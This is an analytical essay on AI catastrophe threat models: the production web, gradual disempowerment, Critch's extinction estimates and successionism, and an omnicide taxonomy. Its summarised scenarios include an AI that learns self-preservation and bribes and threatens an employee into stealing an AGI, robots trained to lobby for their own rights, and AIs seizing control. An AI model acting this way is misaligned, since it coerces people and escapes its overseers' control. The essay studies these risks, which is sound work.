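The disagreement remained when the forum later reviewed the post. An admiring reviewer valued the lesson that a catastrophe "doesn't require an agent to take over the whole world", and thought more work on the scenarios could fix their assumptions about efficient companies. A critic replied that most of the problem is about agents, and said he broadly agreed with Kosoy and Christiano.

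### Does Story 1b answer them?

Critch and Russell wrote Story 1b two years after this discussion, and it addresses one of Christiano's questions. He had asked why a company would want to maximise production. The companies in 1b instead pursue aims that their software learned from business leaders, so the story explains where their goals came from.

But Christiano had already considered a goal of this sort. If machines value production for its own sake, he wrote, one explanation is that somebody who valued it as a means delegated the job to a system that values it as an end. He counted that as a single/single alignment failure. Story 1b fits this explanation closely, because executives pursue size and market share partly for the money and security these bring to people, while the software pursues them without regard to those benefits. The narrator also still describes the companies' objectives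 as misaligned with human well-being. Story 1b therefore gives a more believable account of how the misalignment arose, but that account confirms the objection.

Story 1b leaves his other questions open. The directors still cannot tell whom their companies serve, and still nobody asks the chief executive. Critch's account of the check-ins would have fitted there, so it is surprising that he and Russell left it out.

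The four-step summary after the story is better because it attributes the outcome to the closed web's missing incentives and doesn't mention the software's goals. That suggests a different argument, that people lose their safety because the economy stops depending on them.

### The argument without a villain

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes that argument at length. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is a co-author, and the paper cites Critch and Russell's taxonomy as part of the research on large-scale risks from AI. It treats alignment as a matter of degree, as Critch does, but applies the word to whole societies as well as to software, which most writers don't. In this sense, an economy is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

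They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI replaces human labour, both people's influence over these systems and the systems' dependence on people weaken at once.

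In their coffee example, a customer can buy a cup because a long chain of farmers, shippers and baristas wanted to be paid, and the customer has money mainly because other people will pay for the customer's work. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If companies no longer pay wages, most people lose the money they use to influence what the economy makes, even if no machine disobeys anyone.

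They also offer a cause for the turning point in Story 1b, which the story itself does not give. In a simplified model based on earlier simulations by Korinek and Suh, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks steadily to nothing. Wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Living standards could therefore improve for years and then fall quite suddenly, without any change in the companies' goals.

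Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the "relative" kind, people stay rich through shares, redistribution or a basic income but direct less and less of the economy. In the "absolute" kind, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because nobody maintains the supply chains they depend on. Christiano's 95% savers would be in the first group, with a shrinking share and a great deal of money.

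The paper also has a partial reply to Shulman, who relied on governments to act to save their people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states' need for citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers helped produce public education and wider political rights. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion. By the time people wanted their government to act, it might no longer be working mainly for them.

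They make a similar point about culture, which applies to the factions in Critch's two cultures. A harmful ideology has always needed living followers, so one that destroyed its own community tended to disappear with it. That limit would be weaker if AI systems could also carry and spread ideas. A faction like A′ might then keep growing even as it ruined the people around it.

This supports their claim that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", at least for preventing relative disempowerment. Workers with no savings could lose their income and influence even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly. If the owners then refused to share, very many people could die. Nobody in the 2021 thread gave this case much attention, because they were discussing how shareholders could lose.

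Extinction is harder to reach by this route. The people who own the AI companies and command the army need food and air too. Shulman could say that a government may neglect its citizens for decades and still refuse to let its own leaders suffocate. For everyone to die, and not just for most people to suffer, the last owners must lose control as well. The paper describes that stage as one in which AI systems command a growing share of resources and the economy is devoted to "human-irrelevant goals". It is hard to see whose goals those would be if the systems served their owners. Christiano's question about the steelmaker's profits therefore applies again at this later stage, to a smaller group of people.

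*Gradual Disempowerment* mentions two possibilities that could provide an answer. Some AI systems might effectively own themselves, and their work might be too fast and complex for people to oversee. The first would remove the owners, but an AI that owns itself and does not care whether people live is misaligned by any definition. The second would leave the owners in place but ignorant, like Critch's directors, but they could still ask for the money.

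Later work has mostly taken up the earlier part of the argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents. In its pathway, capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford what they need to survive. No step requires a system with a bad goal. Much of the paper's remedy therefore lies in how society adopts AI and whether it meets people's basic needs, rather than in the software. A generous enough basic income would prevent the last step, although people would then depend on whoever paid it.

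A more recent forum commenter revived Kosoy's argument against the fear that groups that protect human values will lose to groups that don't. He reasoned that if alignment is solved, coordination should be at least as easy for a superintelligent system as anything else it does. He cited the forecast *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a third, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. Such a system would answer Critch's worry about contracts too complicated to write, if both sides could verify what they had built. It would be less help to people who have no AI system to represent them when the treaty is drafted.

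*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios by examining the mechanisms in two of them, the one by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Kasirzadeh, also from 2025. It observes that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption matters for the older dispute too. Critch's boards give up their check-ins because no rival ever pauses, and Christiano's critics, who doubt that vigilance will last, expect people to tire of watching before AI stops improving. If progress instead stalled from time to time, or a few automated companies failed badly and in public, directors would have time and a reason to start asking questions again.

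## How have Critch's views moved since 2023?

Nobody in the 2023 production-web story wants humanity to die out, but a year later Critch predicted that some people would accept it. He explained why in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, an October 2024 essay addressed mainly to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The essay also defends his choice to spend most of his week running a company that helps patients prepare for medical appointments, even though he expects AI to cause human extinction.

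Critch now calls the growth of an economy that can run without humans "industrial dehumanization". It involves the same industries as Story 1b, from mining to freight, and people again die from pollution, lack of resources or armed conflict.

### An 85% chance of extinction

Critch expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, to arrive soon. He gave a 20% chance that it would come in 2025 and an 80% chance that it would come before the end of 2029. He then divided the future into three outcomes:

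| Outcome | Chance | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction after people lose control of one of the first AGIs | 35% | 28 of the 35 points fall before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| Extinction through industrial dehumanization | 50% | 40 of the 50 points fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |
| Survival | 15% | |

The earlier dates are when extinction becomes inevitable, and the later ones are when it is complete.

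The 40-point figure is given as 40% in the copies of the essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but as 44% where Critch quoted the passage in reply to a comment. The 40% is correct, because he puts 80% of the 50% risk in that decade. He probably corrected the essay after writing the reply. The 44% may come from a draft in which the whole risk was 55%, since 80% of 55% is 44%.

The 50% is a share of all possible futures, including those in which people have already lost control. Critch estimates that humanity survives the arrival of AGI in 65% of futures, so the 50% implies about a 77% chance that industrial dehumanization then kills everyone. The description of the November 2024 Doom Debates podcast episode *Andrew Critch vs. Liron Shapira* also presents the slow path as his most likely scenario.

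The new 50% is compatible with the "at least 10%" chance he gave in 2021 of extinction through a race between cultures. The 35% is harder to reconcile with his 3% limit for a takeover by a single power, although losing control of an AGI is not quite the same event. His estimates had been falling in 2021, and he does not explain in the essay why they rose. He attributes his confidence about AGI to years of research and private forecasting, and says he doesn't expect debate to change his mind about it. Readers therefore can't check how he got these figures.

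### People who would accept it

Critch's main reason for expecting industrial dehumanization to end in extinction is "successionism", which he defines as foreseeing that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes and accepting it. He expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too.

Critch also thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are content for humanity to die out for the sake of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive. This is some evidence that the attitude exists in the industry, but he did not take a survey, and people who say such things in conversation may not act on them. His figure for humanity as a whole is a prediction with even less evidence to support it.

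*The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a reason to think the attitude could spread. People find it painful to think about both the progress of AI and its dangers, and an ideology that calls humanity's replacement heroic, desirable or inevitable would relieve the discomfort. If that is right, today's numbers may understate the problem. But other beliefs could relieve the discomfort without requiring anybody to welcome extinction, such as the belief that the dangers are exaggerated.

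Successionism helps answer the main objection from 2021, that the story requires the companies' AI to be misaligned with its owners. In the new account, the AI may do exactly what its owners ask, and the owners don't much care what happens to humanity. Successionism also helps explain the last stage of the story, in which the remaining owners need food and air too. Critch suggests that some successionists may not place much weight on their own survival. This answer is consistent, but it requires an unusual group of people to end up in charge of the economy.

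One commenter doubted that they would. People who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so the commenter thought the harder problem would be agreeing that extinction was approaching and which policies would prevent it. AI could help with both, and Critch's timetable would leave years to use it. Critch could answer that successionists don't have to announce themselves, since he expects people with different motives to form temporary alliances and provide cover for one another. But an alliance of 5% would still have to deceive or outcompete the other 95%, and the essay doesn't explain how it could keep that up for a decade or more.

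The idea is also hard to reconcile with Critch's 2021 claim that the result would be much the same whoever carried out the steps. In 2024 he still worries about "hyper-competitive economic trends", but in his account the outcome now depends on what a particular minority wants. In the 2021 post's terms, he has moved some way from the agent-agnostic explanation towards the agent-focused one. Part of his remedy has changed to match, and he now wants social events and movements that make people glad to be human.

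### Where would the taxonomy put it?

Successionists are not a unified group, because they work for different organisations and have different, sometimes incompatible, reasons for their views. Industrial dehumanization therefore falls under Type 1 in Critch and Russell's tree, along with the production web. The tree's questions about what the creators expected and intended apply only to unified groups, so using it would not reveal that some of the people involved had foreseen the harm.

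This matters because the two stories under Type 1 are about people who don't see what they are contributing to. An overseer who showed them might persuade them to stop, but people who had already foreseen extinction and accepted it would learn nothing from the warning. Type 4, wilful indifference, describes those people much better. But Type 4 assumes a single responsible institution, and a regulator can't use fines to correct an attitude that people hold across thousands of companies.

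Critch lists six attitudes that can lead to successionism. If the leaders of one company held them, the same taxonomy would probably classify the harm as follows:

| Attitude | What the person thinks | Type, for a single company |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism or tribalism | My goals, or my group's, matter more than humanity | 4 |
| Shortsightedness | My immediate goal matters more than what happens afterwards | 4, or 3 if the leaders did not foresee the harm |
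| Misanthropy | Humanity deserves to be destroyed | 5 |
| Sacrificial transhumanism | Humanity is an acceptable price for moving beyond human biology | 4 |
| Sacrificial romanticism | My death, or everyone's, is acceptable for the sake of an AI I love | 4 |
| AI "parentism" | AI systems are humanity's children and should take its place | 4, or 5 if the leaders set out to cause extinction |

The second row is a problem for both Critch's definition and the taxonomy. He compares shortsighted people to oil executives who do nothing to acknowledge global warming, but someone who refuses to consider a danger has not foreseen and accepted it. The minority would be smaller without the shortsighted, but if they count as successionists, then successionism is broader and more ordinary than accepting the end of humanity.

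Critch and Russell could fix the tree by asking about knowledge and intention on both branches. Type 1 would then divide into harms that nobody foresaw and harms that some contributors foresaw and accepted. They would need a threshold, however, because millions of people contribute to an economy and at least one of them will almost always have foreseen the harm.

### Industries that need people alive

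In the 2023 paper, Critch and Russell look mostly to regulators and international overseers to prevent a production web. In the 2024 essay, Critch looks mainly to business. He divides industries into a "machine economy", which builds and maintains machines, and a "human economy", which serves people rather than machines and includes healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He wants the human economy to gain enough from AI over about five years to keep pace with the machine economy.

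He reasons that a company whose customers are people has a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive. If such companies stay rich, they can lobby for those laws. Critch calls this "regulatory capture" by humanity. Economists normally use the term critically, when an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. He also supports laws that require human involvement in industry. One commenter suggested doing this by extending existing rules that only a qualified person may perform certain tasks, such as auditing accounts or practising medicine.

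Critch prefers healthcare to the other human industries partly because it directly benefits people now, whatever happens later. Developers of medical AI also have to work out how to look after people while respecting their autonomy and consent, which is much of what alignment means in practice. Finally, better hospitals in China would alarm the United States less than better education or entertainment, either of which could serve as propaganda, and China would likewise be less alarmed by better American hospitals. Critch has an obvious interest in this conclusion because he runs HealthcareAgents, whose staff and AI tools collect patients' medical records and research their health questions. That interest, which he discloses at length, does not make the argument wrong.

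This change began before the 2023 paper. Critch says he didn't realise until about 2021 that he should be building businesses. In spring 2022 he became full-time chief executive of the company, then called Encultured AI, where he worked with video-game environments before turning to healthcare. He was already pursuing an industrial solution when he and Russell proposed regulatory and technical ones. He still supports regulation, and to address early loss of control he wants governments to forbid fully automated AI research while allowing most other uses of AI.

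The commenters were mostly sceptical. One was ready to bet that a flaw would appear once Critch described the plan in detail, and called the balance between industries "suspiciously" abstract. Another said that machines' great advantage in scale would soon make anything specific to humans look tiny. A third asked how people could keep control of the regulators without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch agreed that they couldn't, and said that people therefore had to keep some power. He said they still have some in healthcare, among other places, because they are the final customers.

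But customers have power only while they can pay. A patient who has lost a job to a robot needs savings, an insurer or government support, and Critch's plan provides none of these. Investors can also leave healthcare. If hospitals became less profitable than data centres, the owners of a hospital company could sell the buildings, invest in data centres and lobby for cheap electricity instead. The plan would work better if governments guaranteed people an income, because companies would then have a lasting reason to compete for that money.

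### Would there be time for a slow extinction?

Another objection was that technology able to replace whole industries could also kill everyone long before industrial dehumanization was complete. The commenter who raised it argued that even if people solved the control problem, somebody could still use obedient AI to destroy humanity, deliberately or by accident, and that attack might be far easier than defence.

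Critch agreed that the faster causes would probably dominate among extinctions completed within the next decade. His slow path continues until as late as 2050. If people lose control of an AI system and it then builds an economy without them, he counts that in the 35%, because nobody could prevent the rest after the loss of control. The other 50% covers only futures in which people keep control of their AI and the successionists among them let the economy dehumanize anyway.

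That settles the arithmetic, but the objection still stands because the three outcomes add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a terrorist using an obedient AI to design a plague in 2033. A war might count as industrial dehumanization, since Critch includes armed conflict among its effects, but a plague like this one has nothing to do with which industries people have automated. Critch would have to consider such events very unlikely or put them in a category where they don't fit.

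### Sorting by intent to kill

Critch gave these faster catastrophes more attention in 2025. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only futures in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They wanted to answer people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?". Their tree begins with whether anyone intended to kill. If so, it asks whether the intent came from a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. They offer one story for each of the five categories:

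| Category | Who becomes self-sufficient | How people die |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | Robots with legal rights, which become the main producers and consumers | Starvation, as solar panels and machines take over farmland |
| States | Countries that automate their industries and trade less | A drone war that escalates automatically |
| Institutions | Robotics companies that mine and manufacture with their own robots | A bioweapon that one company releases while fighting governments |
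| Individuals | Nobody | Attacks that terrorists have practised in simulated worlds |
| AI systems | Two AGIs that have won a war with human allies | The AGIs use people and other living things as fuel and building material |

Four stories, each with a different ending, now include an economy that can do without some or all people. In the story about states, countries have less reason to keep the peace because they no longer need one another's goods. The story about institutions also explains how automated companies could fight, which Story 1b did not. Its robotics companies already have fleets that can defend them, and their employees have become more loyal to the company than to the country.

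The story about AI systems is an example of the combined path that Critch had described in his reply. A social media program learns to preserve itself because its developers trained it to imitate people. It bribes and frightens an employee into stealing an AGI, and the two systems win a world war with human support. They build a self-contained economy only after the war. The surviving humans don't notice it because they are no longer allowed to investigate such things.

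The unintentional story is the closest to the production web, and it answers two old questions about it. Robots buy things as well as make them, so companies still have customers after people lose their incomes. Robots also gain the vote, so humans become a minority of the electorate and governments are less likely to act to save them. Both answers depend on countries giving legal rights to huge numbers of robots by about 2030, which is a much stronger assumption than anything in Story 1b. In the story, people sympathise with robots as friends, and developers have trained many robots to argue for their own rights.

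This new tree does not solve the problem that successionism poses for the old one. Critch and Tsimerman describe their unintentional story as one in which many people accept the deaths as a side effect of progress but nobody has the goal of killing. This puts people who know and accept what is coming in the same category as people who have no idea. Criminal law usually treats someone who knowingly takes a grave risk with other people's lives more severely than someone who is unaware of the risk. The story also barely fits its own description, because robots kill violent human protesters "as pests". It still counts as unintentional under Critch and Tsimerman's rules only because most people die of hunger and other side effects rather than in those killings.

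Critch and Tsimerman leave out solutions. They think many exist, but that most require deciding who should have the power to prevent such events, a political question they consider outside the scope of their paper. They don't mention healthcare or the other human industries as a defence.

### What later work takes from the 2023 paper

Critch and Tsimerman's two-sentence summary of the 2023 taxonomy is not very accurate. They say the taxonomy is based on whether there was an intent to cause harm, does not treat the number of people involved as a variable, and does not explicitly consider omnicide. But the taxonomy's first question, about a unified group, is at least partly about how many parties were involved, and extinction is one possible ending of Story 1b. The summary is fair only in that none of the six types is specifically about killing everyone.

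Others have used the paper lightly too. Kulveit and colleagues cite it as background in *Gradual Disempowerment*, although their argument is close to that of Story 1b. The AI risk repository makes more use of the paper's contents. Its compilers split existing classifications into separate risks and regrouped them under their own headings. They recorded whether each harm was intentional, but not whether a unified group was responsible for it. The repository lists the six types as database entries, without the tree meant to show that they were exhaustive.

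Research on systems with many agents has a more precise way to handle the tree's first question. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a 2017 paper by Alechina, Halpern and Logan on who is responsible when a team's plan fails. Joseph Halpern had earlier worked out with Hana Chockler how to measure responsibility by degrees. In their approach, an agent that contributed to an outcome has responsibility

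$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent alone. Suppose a production web has 100 companies and keeps running as long as at least 60 remain. One company's departure would stop it only if 40 others had already left, so each company has a responsibility of 1/41, or about 2.4%. If the web needed all 100, each company could stop it alone and would be fully responsible. Critch and Russell's tree puts both webs in Type 1 if the companies are not a unified group, although in the second web a regulator would have to persuade only one of them.

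Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately, by averaging an agent's responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible. An owner who was certain the web was harmless would have no blame for the deaths it caused. A successionist who was certain the web would kill everyone, and knew how many companies it needed, would have the full 1/41 of blame.
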